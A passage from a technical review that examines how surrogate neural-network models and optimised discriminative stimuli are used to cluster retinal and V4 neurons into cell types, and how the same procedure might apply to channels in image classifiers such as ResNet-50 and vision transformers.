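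One possible reason is that some types respond to similar stimuli. The slow OFF cells responded 81% as strongly to the fast OFF clip as to their own. Such types differ mainly in degree, so an algorithm that searches for one stimulus per type may have trouble finding one that isolates a single type.

### Area V4

For V4, Burg and colleagues used recordings of neurons responding to greyscale photographs. They report twelve clusters, whose images show curves and textures like those earlier studies found V4 neurons prefer. The images are fairly selective, since each cluster responded to any other cluster's image at most 69% as strongly as to its own. In the six-cluster mouse run, this figure reached 78%.

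A second run started from ten clusters instead of five and also ended with twelve. The ARI between the two runs was 0.53, which means that many pairs of neurons shared a cluster in one run but not the other.

The number twelve also depends on a cut-off, because the team dropped every cluster with fewer than six neurons in the test set. The second run's twelve clusters contain 139 test neurons, but the test set was 20% of 1,030 neurons, or 206. The other 67 or so were apparently in at least 14 clusters of five neurons or fewer. The run would then have found at least 26 clusters, and the twelve reported would leave out about a third of the test neurons. Both runs ended with twelve clusters above the cut-off, but this is weak evidence that V4 has twelve types.

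The tiny clusters could be rare types, neurons that the surrogate predicts badly, or fragments of a population that has no real divisions. There are no established types to check against, so it is impossible to tell which from the data. Burg and colleagues had another grouping of the same neurons, based on their maximally exciting inputs (MEIs), and used it to select neurons and balance the test set. They don't report how well their clusters match it.

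### Grouping V4 neurons by their preferred images

That other grouping came from a preliminary version of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, by Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026). They recorded more than 1,200 neurons from two macaques in 100 sessions and fitted a surrogate model. They first found each neuron's preferred images and then grouped those images, instead of looking for images that separate groups.

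The team ran the search for an MEI 50 times for each of the 889 neurons whose responses the surrogate predicted best, starting from a different random image each time. They kept every image that produced at least 90% of the neuron's best predicted response, which left 19,688 images. They then trained a network to place each image as a point on a flat map. The network received two copies of each image, each rotated, shifted and resized at random, and learned to place the two close together and copies of different images far apart.

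On the finished map, images with similar patterns formed separate groups. A clustering algorithm that detects dense regions found 17 groups, and the team assigned 828 of the 889 neurons to one of them. One group preferred eye-like patterns, another preferred grids, and others preferred fur-like textures or curved edges.

This approach can leave a neuron unclustered, as it did with 61 of them. That is an advantage over Burg and colleagues' search for discriminative stimuli, which assigns every neuron to some cluster. This approach also treats a pattern and its rotated copy as similar, so the groups reflect the kind of pattern more than its orientation. A researcher may not want this, because two neurons that prefer the same stripes at different angles compute different functions of the image.

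The islands on the map are weaker evidence for separate types than they look. The training pushes different images apart, which could create gaps that don't exist in the neurons' tuning. The team also chose the clustering settings that left the fewest images unassigned.

Willeke and colleagues checked the groups without the map by using the surrogate to predict how all 889 neurons would respond to each image. In all 17 groups, the predicted responses to two images from the same group were more alike than those to images from different groups. This shows that the groups are not arbitrary, but a continuum cut into 17 pieces would give the same result. In its assessment, the journal calls the evidence generally solid but asks for more controls, particularly on how much the results depend on modelling choices.

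The groups also seem to match the position of neurons in the brain. The team lowered each electrode probe straight down into the cortex, and neurons along the same probe often preferred similar images. In one test, 25 observers saw nine images from a single session beside nine from randomly chosen neurons and judged which set looked more alike. They picked the single session 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. All the observers came from the research groups involved, but they had no way of knowing which set was which. Most artificial networks can't provide this kind of evidence because their channels have no meaningful position within a layer.

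### The resemblance to artificial units

Willeke and colleagues compared their groups of V4 neurons with units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Other researchers had already used images optimised to excite the units in one of its early layers to sort them by hand into families such as "oriented fur", "eyes/circles/loops" and "divots/boundaries". Several of the V4 groups closely resemble these families. The team suggests that brains and artificial networks may arrive at similar ways of encoding images.

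If that is right, a method that finds groups in V4 might well find similar groups in a vision network. But the surrogate complicates the comparison because its core is ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, and the team kept its weights fixed while fitting the readouts. The surrogate can therefore only represent a V4 neuron as a weighted combination of features ResNet-50 had already learned, followed by a simple nonlinear step. Gradient ascent through this model will tend to produce images that resemble those obtained from other image classifiers, even if the neurons would respond just as strongly to something else.

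The team showed that real neurons respond to the patterns in these images. In each of 24 sessions with one monkey, they fitted a model, computed MEIs for the six neurons it predicted best, and showed them to the animal on the same day. They could follow 55 neurons reliably from the first part of a session to the second. On average, these neurons responded more strongly to their own MEI than to the best matching pieces of 5,000 natural photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether a surrogate with a different core would have produced images that look less like those of InceptionV1.

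The researchers also made the comparison by eye. They did not measure how similar the V4 groups are to the families of units in InceptionV1, which people had identified by judgement, or test whether the artificial units form groups when an algorithm sorts them. The resemblance is a reason to try clustering artificial units, but it doesn't yet show that an algorithm can find types among them.

### Would the stimuli identify living cells?

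Burg and colleagues propose that a laboratory could compute their stimuli once, then show them to new cells to identify each cell's type during the experiment, without training another surrogate. They used a simulation to estimate how long this would take in the mouse retina.

The simulation took the surrogate's predicted response of each cell to each of the seven clips and added random variation, based on how much that cell's recorded responses had varied when the experimenters repeated a stimulus. It then averaged the noisy responses over several repeats and assigned the cell to the clip with the highest average. With nine repeats of all seven clips, which take 1 minute 45 seconds, the simulation identified the clusters more accurately than a classifier that used responses to the chirp. That classifier was right for 73.5% of cells and needed 2 minutes 12 seconds of recording, so the clips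 save 27 seconds, or 20%.

This comparison is circular. The surrogate's prediction without noise determines which cluster counts as correct for a cell, and the test is whether the same prediction with noise leads to the same cluster. With enough repeats, the accuracy has to approach 100%, even if the surrogate describes the living cell badly. The chirp classifier did not have this advantage. The simulation measures how quickly averaging removes the noise, which is useful for planning an experiment, but it does not test whether the assigned types are right.

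The estimate also assumes that every clip is centred on the cell's receptive field. If the recorded cells are spread over a large area, the experimenter would have to show the clips at several positions, which could easily use up the 27 seconds. The chirp covers the whole screen, so it reaches all the cells at once.

Burg and colleagues acknowledge that the final test of their stimuli would be an experiment on living animals. But they point out that other teams used the same surrogates and optimiser to produce MEIs for single cells, and that these images excited the real cells in both the mouse retina and V4.

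This evidence is relevant, but most of it concerns whether a stimulus excites its target, which is the easier half of the problem. A discriminative stimulus must also avoid exciting other clusters, and the surrogate could predict strong responses well while being wrong about weak ones. The V4 experiment by Willeke and colleagues partly tests this, because they also showed neurons the MEIs of other neurons from the same session. The neurons responded more to their own MEIs than to those of the other neurons, and the surrogate predicted responses to all these images about as well as responses to ordinary photographs, with a mean correlation of 0.61. That is encouraging for step 3 of the algorithm, which relies on each neuron preferring the right stimulus. But the experiment used the best-predicted neurons from each session, and each image was made for a single neuron, not a cluster.

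Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which living cells were shown the discriminative stimuli. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) mentions them as an extension of earlier work on optimising stimuli. More recent work on typing retinal cells has used other methods. In *End-to-end pipeline to achieve state-of-the-art cell typing* (2024), Boscarino, Azeglio, Buffet and colleagues also train a surrogate, but they use it to predict each cell's responses to discs of different sizes and pass those predictions to a classifier based on known types.

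Di Giglio (2026), in *Designing Novel Stimuli for Selective Activation and Functional Classification*, presents a moving "barcode" of black and white stripes of different widths as a hand-designed alternative to the chirp. Mouse retinal cells responded to it more strongly and reliably than to the chirp. In preliminary results, cells that the chirp could not separate fell into finer clusters, and the receptive fields within these clusters formed mosaics. Retinal researchers check for this tiling to confirm a cell type, and the check requires no surrogate. Burg and colleagues do not report it for their own clusters, and the mouse clusters would probably fail it, since most combine several types whose receptive fields overlap.

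As a stricter test, the researchers propose showing the stimuli to living tissue, noting which cells respond to each one, and then measuring gene activity in those same cells. If the cells that respond to one stimulus also share a genetic profile, that would support the cluster with evidence that neither the surrogate nor the optimiser could have influenced.

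## Clusters that come from the surrogate model

Burg and colleagues' algorithm works entirely with predicted responses. If the surrogate predicts the same responses for two types of cell, the algorithm will merge them. If the surrogate makes intermediate cells look like one extreme or the other, the algorithm may find groups in a continuum. Merging has almost certainly happened with mouse retinal cells. Whether surrogates also create groups is less clear, but there are good reasons to suspect they do.

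### Cells that prefer one direction of motion

Some retinal ganglion cells respond to movement in one direction and hardly at all to movement in the opposite direction. Four of the 17 mouse types are named for this direction selectivity, and they make up 87 of the 621 test cells. The clustering mixed them with other types. In the six-cluster run, for example, one cluster contained 79% of the cells of a direction-selective ON-OFF type and 77% of another ON-OFF type without that label. In the main run, none of the seven optimised clips showed significant sideways motion.

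Burg and colleagues think the surrogate's filters and training films made direction selectivity harder to learn. The filters are space-time separable, meaning that each one is a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a fixed time course. A single separable filter responds equally strongly to the same stripes drifting left or right. To prefer one direction, a filter has to weight one position at a short delay and the neighbouring position at a longer one, which no single product of a pattern and a time course can do. A network can still build the preference by adding up several filters with different patterns and timings. The training films also contained a biased sample of motion, which gave the surrogate less opportunity to learn direction selectivity.

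To check this explanation, the team built a second version of the classifier that labels the cells, using only the chirp responses and leaving out the moving bars and the size of the cell body. Accuracy fell from 79% to 49%, and the reduced classifier confused many of the types that the clustering had merged, such as OFF with ON-OFF types. The team concludes that the algorithm found fewer clusters because the finer types can't be told apart reliably without the missing information.

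The test supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The reduced classifier lost direction selectivity and cell size together, so the drop doesn't show how much direction alone contributes. The classifier also had less information than the surrogate because the chirp lacks the colour and spatial detail of the training films, and one of the seven clusters depends on a preference for opposing colours. The 49% is therefore not an upper limit on what the clustering could have achieved, and some of the merging may have come from the search for stimuli or the splitting rule.

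A more direct test would be to show the surrogate the same moving bars shown to the real cells and compare direction preferences cell by cell. The full classifier already uses the recordings this would need, but Burg and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Why a user can't see the problem

Burg and colleagues describe the missing direction selectivity as "a limitation of the predictive model, not of our procedure". This distinction is fair for someone who wants to improve the method, because the same algorithm might separate these cells if it had a better surrogate.

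It helps much less with interpreting a set of clusters. A cluster that merges two types can have a very selective stimulus and a high score, because the objective uses only cluster means and ignores how much the members differ. Trying to split the cluster doesn't help either if the surrogate predicts the same responses for both types. The team could diagnose the problem in the mouse retina only because other researchers had already classified the cells with moving bars. Without such independent labels, as in V4, the same failure would go unnoticed, so the surrogate is in effect part of the procedure.

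Good predictions are only a partial safeguard. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight surrogates on the same recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of three freely moving mice. The surrogates differed only in the layers that process the image. The team then froze them and trained linear classifiers on their hidden activity to find out what information it contained.

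Two of the surrogates predicted the neurons about equally well, with mean correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Their hidden activity was also equally useful for detecting a faint target. But the classifiers identified which of eight orientations a striped pattern had 78% of the time with one surrogate and 61% with the other. All eight surrogates contained little information about the direction of moving dots. The best reached 56% accuracy on average across easy and hard versions of the task, where guessing would give 50%, and most stayed close to chance.

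Across the eight surrogates, those that predicted the neurons better tended to contain more of this information, with correlations of 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for the faint target. The poor results for motion don't prove that the predicted neurons lack direction selectivity, because Lima and colleagues tested hidden units and used dot patterns unlike the training videos. Still, two surrogates with nearly the same prediction score can differ considerably in a property that might define a cell type.

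### How a sparse readout can create groups

A short recording contains too little data to estimate many readout weights per neuron accurately, so researchers often add an L1 penalty. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many small weights to zero, so each neuron's readout uses only a few features. Burg and colleagues use the penalty in their surrogates for the marmoset retina and V4. They don't mention it for the mouse retina, where the core has only 16 features.

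A toy calculation, which comes from none of the papers, shows how the penalty could turn a continuum into groups. Suppose the core has two features that are uncorrelated and equally strong (orthonormal), and a neuron's true weights on them are cos θ and sin θ. A neuron at 0 degrees uses only the first feature, one at 90 degrees uses only the second, and one at 45 degrees uses both equally. The neurons are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, so there are no gaps and no types. If training minimises half the squared error plus the penalty, the fitted weight is

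$$\hat w = \max(w - \lambda,\ 0)$$

where *w* is the true weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. This is called soft-thresholding.

With λ = 0.3, every neuron below 17.5 degrees loses its weight on the second feature, because the sine of 17.5 degrees is about 0.3. Every neuron above 72.5 degrees loses its weight on the first. These ranges cover 35 of the 90 degrees, so about 39% of the neurons end up exactly on an axis. The penalty also moves the others towards the nearer axis, for example from 30 degrees to 19. After fitting, 54% of the neurons lie within 10 degrees of an axis, compared with 22% in the true population, and the density around 45 degrees falls by about two fifths.

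The clustering algorithm uses the predicted responses, and these change too. Suppose it divides the neurons at 45 degrees and finds an image that drives only the first feature. The second cluster responds to this image 41% as strongly as the first in the true population, but only 22% as strongly in the surrogate. So the clusters look much better separated than they are. All the neurons on an axis also prefer the same stimulus, because their predicted responses depend on a single feature.

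The size of the effect depends on the penalty and on how strongly the neurons respond. With λ = 0.1, only 13% of the neurons end up on an axis. If all the true weights were half as large, λ = 0.3 would put 82% of them there. A sparse readout could therefore affect weakly responding cells the most, and the resulting groups would partly reflect response strength. The effect is hard to estimate in the V4 surrogate, which has 1,024 features, many of them probably correlated. Refitting the surrogate with several penalties and clustering each version would show whether the twelve clusters depend on the penalty.

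### Readouts that change from one fit to the next

In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues found that the L1 penalty was important for obtaining structured clusters with the newer kind of readout, which takes its features from a single point in the image. They studied surrogates of V1 in seven mice and trained each design three times from different random starting weights. They then sorted the neurons by their readout weights into 5 to 100 clusters and measured how well the clusterings agreed.

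The penalty may have created this structure, as in the toy calculation, or revealed structure that was already there. A core usually has more features than it needs, so many different lists of weights describe nearly the same neuron. Without a penalty, two neurons that compute the same function may get quite different lists, which would hide a real type. The team found some support for this second explanation when they removed half of the features. The predictions got no worse, and the clusters became more consistent between fits.

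*Learning to cluster neuronal function*, which summarises the same study, reports that the older readout, in which every neuron has a spatial mask, gave more consistent clusters than the newer one but predicted responses less accurately. Choosing the readout that predicts best may therefore give less stable clusters. Agreement was too low with any of the readouts to support a claim of distinct cell types.

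Burg and colleagues' algorithm avoids part of this problem because it never compares readout weights. Unlike methods that cluster the weights directly, it treats two neurons alike if their weights predict the same response to every image. But two fits can predict the same responses to ordinary images and different responses to the unusual ones that an optimiser produces. Turishcheva and colleagues found that their improvements made the clusters more consistent, but the older readout still reproduced the neurons' tuning more consistently, so stable clusters don't guarantee that the predicted neurons behave the same way in every fit.

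Burg and colleagues reduce this variation in both retinas by averaging the predictions of five networks trained from different starting weights. Averaging helps with errors that differ between networks, but it can't correct an error that all five share, such as weak direction selectivity.

### Clusters inside a surrogate of the visual cortex

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters directly inside a surrogate, the large model of the mouse visual cortex that Wang and colleagues built. They showed the model 88 sequences of drifting stripes, lines and dots and recorded its units as if they were neurons. From the responses they built encoding manifolds, maps in which each point is a neuron or unit and nearby points have similar responses.

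In maps of real neurons made for comparison, mouse retinal cells formed separate clusters that matched known types, while V1 neurons formed a continuum. The model's readout stage split into many isolated clusters, almost every one from a single feature map, and resembled neither the retina nor V1. Units within a feature map responded nearly identically, varying less than real retinal cells of one type. At the model's final output, the map was continuous again, much like V1's.

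These clusters are made of the surrogate's intermediate units, not the neurons it predicts. Some clustering is unsurprising at this stage because the units in a feature map share a filter. Each neuron's readout weights then mix many feature maps, which fills the gaps between clusters. Burg and colleagues' algorithm would work with the final output, so this model is evidence that a surrogate can predict a continuum of neurons even when its intermediate units form sharply separated clusters.

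The result also suggests that the gaps might survive if a strong penalty left each neuron with only one or two feature maps. The predicted neurons would then probably inherit the clusters. But a shared core alone evidently doesn't force neurons into types, since several teams have clustered the readout weights of mouse V1 surrogates without finding well-separated groups, according to *Learning to cluster neuronal function*.

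Bertram and colleagues recommend that future readouts use fewer feature maps, mix them more, and match their number to the diversity of biological cell types. This might make the model's interior more like a brain, but it could complicate counting cell types. If a designer expects 30 types and gives the readout 30 feature maps, finding 30 clusters afterwards would be weak evidence that the tissue has 30 types.

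*Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found a group of units produced by the model's padding and unrelated to the neurons. Padding adds extra border values so that a filter can run right up to the edge of an image. The units were in the model's early layers, responded strongly to every stimulus and formed their own arm on the map. They came from several feature maps, so a shared filter couldn't explain them. When the team sampled only units from the central part of each feature map, the arm disappeared. Any convolutional network with padding could contain a similar group, so it is worth checking where a cluster's units lie in their feature maps before interpreting its stimulus.

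### A second surrogate for the same retina

Burg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the surrogate affects the clusters. They built another surrogate for the mouse retina, with three convolutional layers instead of two and filters of different sizes. With this surrogate, the algorithm found eight clusters instead of seven. They describe the results as similar and take this as a sign of "a certain degree of robustness to model details".

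The paper doesn't report an adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two clusterings, but its percentages and cluster sizes imply a value of about 0.48. The median for repeat runs on the original surrogate was 0.67, so changing the surrogate seems to have altered the clusters more than a typical restart did. However, the paper shows only one run on the second surrogate, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

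With the second surrogate, all 16 test cells in the small colour-opponent cluster stayed together, although their new cluster also included about 13 slow ON cells. One of the two slow ON clusters broke up, and its 61 cells spread across three new clusters, with no more than about 24 in any of them. In the median repeat on the original surrogate, 34 of those cells had stayed together in a cluster of their own. The second surrogate also split most of the "OFF suppressed 2" cluster into two parts. That split could be real, since the label probably covers several types.

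Even perfect agreement between the two surrogates would have been limited evidence, because both learned from the same recordings and films, and both combine a shared core with a readout for each neuron. A bias in the films would affect both in the same way. A stronger comparison would use different films, different kinds of core and several runs on each surrogate. Burg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet studied systematically how the choice of surrogate affects the results.

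### Tests where the right answer is known

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew, so they could check whether a surrogate described its target correctly. They recorded 3,000 units per layer while the target network processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They then used linear regression to predict those units' responses from the features of six candidate networks, as neuroscientists often do to compare models with the brain. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different starting weights.

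The correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers in three of the networks. Some layers of ResNet18, which passes information only forwards, best matched CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain area might have concluded that the area uses feedback. Another common measure, which compares the activity of whole layers, ranked the correct architecture first every time, although some of the wrong ones came close.

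A surrogate with the wrong architecture would still give the right clusters if it predicted every response correctly, because a functional type depends on how a cell responds to images. But its predictions may be correct only for images like those in its training data, and the stimuli that the algorithm optimises are often unlike any film or photograph the surrogate learned from.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested what happens with new stimuli. They used a simulated zebrafish larva in which they knew every connection between 36 neural units. Stripes moved past the fish's two eyes in one of four combinations of directions. They used three combinations for training and kept the fourth for a final test. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate models as computer code, and a search algorithm favoured those that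 best predicted the units' activity.

On familiar stimuli, the best candidate's error was almost ten times smaller than that of established forecasting methods. Its predictions were much worse on the fourth combination, which was new. It also got the mechanism wrong, because it relied on connections within a group of units that, in the simulation, has no internal connections and receives its input from an earlier group. When the team gave the search a list of which connections existed, without their strengths, the best model predicted the new stimulus far better, and the error in its connections was more than 30 times smaller.

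The simulation differs from a vision surrogate in important ways. It has only 36 units and no recording noise, and its models predict activity from past activity as well as from sensory input. Images optimised on vision surrogates have also excited real neurons in several experiments, which is direct evidence that these surrogates can work on unusual stimuli. But the best unconstrained model failed on a new combination of familiar stripes, which is a smaller change than going from natural films to an optimised clip. High accuracy on held-out films is therefore not enough reason to trust a surrogate's predictions for a discriminative stimulus, especially for the clusters it is supposed to leave quiet.

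### Comparing a surrogate with its original

A researcher could use an artificial network to test the surrogate's effect on the clusters directly. They could record the responses of a few thousand units to natural images, add noise to imitate a brain recording, and fit a surrogate to the noisy responses. They would then run the clustering algorithm once on the surrogate's predictions and once on the network's own responses. Any difference between the two sets of clusters beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the surrogate.

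To measure that variation, the researcher would repeat the clustering several times on the original and on several separately trained surrogates. Three numbers matter: the average ARI between runs on the original, between runs on different surrogates, and between the original and the surrogates. The values in this table are invented to show how the results might look:

| Original with original | Surrogate with surrogate | Original with surrogate | Likely explanation |
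|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | The surrogates preserve the groups |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The surrogates share an error that changes the groups |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Each surrogate changes the groups in its own way |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | The surrogates make a weakly grouped population look clearly grouped |

Repeat runs on surrogates alone can't distinguish the first case from the second. Apart from the single run on a second surrogate, Burg and colleagues report only repeats of this kind.

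Two studies have already done parts of this test. Klindt and colleagues' surrogate separated four VGG-19 channels, but that was an easy case because there was no continuum that the surrogate could have broken up. Han and colleagues used many more units and several kinds of network, but they compared overall scores instead of groups of units.

The researcher could also build a population of artificial neurons whose correct grouping is known, making each neuron a weighted sum of features from some network. In one version, the weights would vary smoothly, as in the toy calculation. In another, they would form tight, separate bunches, some differing in only one property, such as direction selectivity. The surrogate would be creating types if it produced clearer groups in the smooth population than the original did, and merging types if it joined two bunches that the original kept separate.

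Finally, the researcher could show the surrogate's optimised stimuli to the original network and count how many units respond most to the stimulus of their assigned cluster. This experiment still has to be done on living cells, but it would take very little time on an artificial network. The surrogate's core should differ from the network under study, because if both were ResNet-50 with the same weights, the surrogate would already contain the right features and the test would be far easier than with a brain.

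## Running the method on a network's own units

With an artificial network, a researcher can run the algorithm directly on the units, which avoids the surrogate and any distortion it causes. The network's weights are enough to compute the exact activations and gradients that the search needs.

Data are also far easier to get from a network than from neurons. Even with 100 recording sessions, Willeke and colleagues' surrogate predicted the V4 neurons' average responses with a mean correlation of only 0.43. Sending one photograph through ResNet-50, the image classifier inside that surrogate, gives the true activations of 1,024 channels in a single layer.

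A surrogate would become useful again if outsiders could send images to a network and read its activations without access to its weights. They could fit a surrogate to get gradients, or use a search method that doesn't need gradients, such as the genetic algorithms that neuroscientists have used to find images for real neurons. If the network returned only its final answer, neither approach would work for the hidden units.

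### A procedure for one layer

Burg and colleagues' steps need few changes for a convolutional layer. All the units in a channel apply the same filter, so one unit per channel is enough:

1. Pick a position near the middle of the layer's feature maps and record every channel's activation there for about 10,000 natural images.
2. Standardise each channel's activations over those images.
3. Assign the channels at random to *K* starting clusters and choose a temperature τ.
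4. For each cluster, start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the objective $J_c$. Rescale the image to a fixed strength after every step.
5. Send the *K* finished images through the network and move each channel to the cluster whose image drives it most.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no channel moves, then test whether splitting any cluster raises the average score.

The average strength of natural images of the same size is a sensible value for step 4. The temperature needs more thought. Suppose each image produces a mean response of 5 standard deviations in its own cluster and 0 in the others. The target's term in the objective then equals the sum of all the other terms when

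$$\tau = \frac{5}{\ln(K-1)}$$

This gives a temperature τ of 1.7 for 20 clusters and 0.7 for 1,024. A much higher or lower temperature would suppress the other clusters less. A researcher may want to lower τ as the number of clusters grows, but has to keep it fixed while testing a split, because scores at different temperatures aren't comparable.

### What it would cost

With 20 clusters, 500 steps per image and 30 rounds, the alternation takes 20 × 500 × 30 = 300,000 forward and backward passes through the network to cluster one layer. The number of channels doesn't affect this total, since one pass computes them all. The total is about a quarter of the passes needed to go once through the 1.28 million or so training photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. Training usually goes through them dozens of times.

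If the researcher also tests a split of each of the 20 clusters, optimising all 21 images for 500 steps each time, one round of tests adds 210,000 passes. Burg and colleagues reduce the computation by using very short searches here, so the outcome depends partly on luck. On an artificial network, it is feasible to run full searches and repeat them. Even a 39-run temperature sweep like the one they ran for the mouse retina would need only 11.7 million passes, not counting splitting.

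### Each channel is already a type

It is much less clear what the clusters would mean. A retinal cell type is one function repeated across the visual field. Weight sharing repeats each channel's function in the same way, so each channel already corresponds to a retinal cell type.

Clustering all the units would therefore reveal nothing new. In the ResNet-50 layer that the V4 surrogate uses, a 224 × 224 image produces 14 × 14 positions in each of 1,024 channels, or 200,704 units. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the image. Away from the edges, units in the same channel respond identically when a stimulus is shifted by a multiple of 16 pixels to centre it on each of them, so Step 5 would always keep them together. At best, the algorithm would return the list of channels, which is already in the network's code.

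Clustering the channels can show whether the types fall into families. Such families exist in the retina, where the seven mouse clusters mostly matched broad groups such as slow ON cells. But the tiling check that retinal researchers use doesn't work for channels, because each channel covers the whole image by itself. Any cluster with two or more channels would look like several types lumped together.

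A network's channels may not form families at all. Many cells with the same function are useful in the eye because each covers a different part of the visual field, but a network gains little from a second channel that duplicates the first.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can perform well without its units forming distinct groups. The team trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pulled together the responses of hidden units that preferred the same digit. Both versions classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The units of the ordinary networks formed a continuum, with graded responses to several digits, while the extra term produced distinct groups that each specialised in one digit. Because the team created these groups deliberately, the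 experiment doesn't show which arrangement is more common in large image classifiers.

The algorithm could also miss real families. Suppose eight channels detect the same curve at eight different angles, and each responds with 8 to its own angle and 1 to the others. An image of the curve at any one of these angles produces a mean response of only 1.9 across the family, so the algorithm would tend to split it up. A family grouped by hand, such as InceptionV1's "oriented fur", would be split up in the same way if its channels prefer different angles.

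One remedy is to treat angle the way the algorithm already treats position, by rotating each image to 16 angles and counting only each channel's best response. This would increase the basic alternation to 4.8 million passes, which is still modest.

### How unrelated channels can form a cluster

An image can contain several patterns at once, so channels with different functions can respond to the same image. A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how this could mislead the algorithm.

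Suppose a layer has four channels, A, B, C and D. Each channel's response equals the strength of its own pattern in the image. The patterns don't overlap, and the whole image has a fixed strength (L2 norm) of 8. The random start puts A and B in one cluster and C and D in the other.

The best image for the first cluster contains the patterns of A and B, each with a strength of 5.7, because 5.7² + 5.7² is about 8². It drives both channels and leaves C and D at zero. The best image for the second cluster drives C and D and leaves A and B at zero. No channel changes cluster in step 5, so the loop stops, even though A and B have nothing in common. If the random start had paired A with C, that pairing would have been just as stable and scored the same.

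This is much less likely in a population that contains many copies of a few functions. If A had an exact copy in the other cluster, every image would drive both equally, and step 5 would put them in the same cluster. The retina has many near-copies, but a layer of channels may have hardly any.

Splitting can undo the false pairs. At a temperature of 1.6, the mean score is 0.66 for the two pairs and 1.37 for four single-channel clusters, so the splitting rule would continue until every channel had its own cluster. In a layer of 1,024 unrelated channels, the correct answer would be 1,024 clusters, and a run that stopped at 20 or 40 would return largely arbitrary groups.

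Real channels fall between these extremes because their preferred patterns partly overlap. If a run has no limit on the number of clusters, comparing the number it produces with the number of channels would give a rough measure of how much the channels duplicate each other.

A researcher can test the groups by repeating the clustering from different random starts. If the groups are arbitrary, the runs should disagree, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) near 0. The researcher could also optimise the images on 80% of the channels and test them on the rest, much as Burg and colleagues did with neurons. If the channels in each group share a function, each held-out channel should respond to its best image about as strongly as the other channels respond to theirs. If each image only combines the patterns of particular channels, the held-out channels will mostly respond weakly to every image.

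### One channel against the rest

With one channel per cluster, the objective is to drive one unit and silence all the others, which researchers had tried before. Bashivan and colleagues often failed to do this for recording sites in V4, even in their model. Willeke and colleagues point out that each of those sites, unlike a network channel, probably mixed signals from several neurons, which may have made some of them harder to isolate.

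Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, tried something similar on VGG-16, an older image classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers. They altered a photograph so that one channel's feature map stayed the same while the activations of all the other channels in the layer shrank, rather than looking for the strongest possible response. They tested four channels per block with 180 photographs each.

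The method worked fairly well. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the chosen channel's map scored between 0.77 and 0.92 in the five blocks. Suppressing the other channels lowered the chosen channel's score only slightly. In a separate comparison, removing the suppression term raised that score from 0.84 to 0.89, but it also raised the other channels' mean squared activation from 0.25 to 2.66.

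The remaining activation was 0.55 in the second block and 0.34 in the third, but only 0.07 in the last two. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that channels in the middle of the network are more closely related and harder to separate. But some of this difference may come from the general level of activity, since an older method without a suppression term also left much less activation in the fifth block than in the third. The suppression left roughly a quarter of the older method's activation in both of those blocks, and only 7% in the fourth.

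If most channels are this easy to isolate, the splitting rule will probably tend to give each channel its own cluster. The middle blocks look like a better place to search for larger groups. But the experiment only preserved responses that photographs had already produced, and it might be harder to make an image selective when it also has to activate a channel strongly.

### Dead channels, negative activations and padding

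Some channels may never respond to any natural image. Their standard deviation is zero, so step 2 would divide by zero, and the search usually has no gradient to follow. It is best to remove these channels and report how many there were.

Standardising inflates the responses of channels that respond very rarely. Adding a small constant to every channel's standard deviation would limit this effect.

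Activations can be negative if the researcher records them before the rule that sets negative values to zero, or if the network uses a different rule. A strongly negative activation may be as informative as a positive one, but the clustering algorithm uses only what excites a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about optimising images for a network's units, also covers images that make an activation as negative as possible. One solution for clustering is to enter each channel twice, once with its sign reversed, and let the two copies join different clusters.

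Padding, which produced a misleading group of units in a surrogate of the mouse visual cortex, can affect most of a layer. In the common version of ResNet-50, units in the layer that the V4 surrogate uses have receptive fields of 107 × 107 pixels. With a 224 × 224 image, only 49 of the 196 positions have receptive fields entirely inside the image. With a 100 × 100 image, the size that Burg and colleagues used for V4, none do, so padding affects even the central unit. The outer pixels of a receptive field usually have little influence, but a larger image avoids the problem.

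### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, don't fit the procedure as well. ViT-B/16, a common one, divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches. It represents each patch by a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds one more token for the whole image. Every layer applies the same weights to all the tokens, but it also combines information from different tokens, and each token includes information about its position.

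As a result, a number in a token can depend on the entire image from the first layer onwards, so there is no limited receptive field on which to centre a stimulus. The same entry in two tokens also need not be the same function of each token's surroundings.

Bertram and colleagues note that these networks have no "canonical neuron axis", meaning no obvious choice of what to count as a neuron. They count every number in every token separately, which gives 197 × 768 = 151,296 candidates, and keep 2,000 that respond strongly. Clustering units defined this way would have the same problem as showing one film to the whole retina. Units in different tokens might respond to the same pattern at different places, and the algorithm could group them by place instead of function.

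Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat each of the 768 entries as a channel and combine its values across all the tokens. The clustering algorithm could use these 768 units without centring anything, but combining the tokens may favour images that repeat a pattern everywhere, and it hides whether a unit responds weakly in many places or strongly in one. The images they optimised for ViT-B/16 looked more diffuse than those for three convolutional networks, though this was judged by eye.

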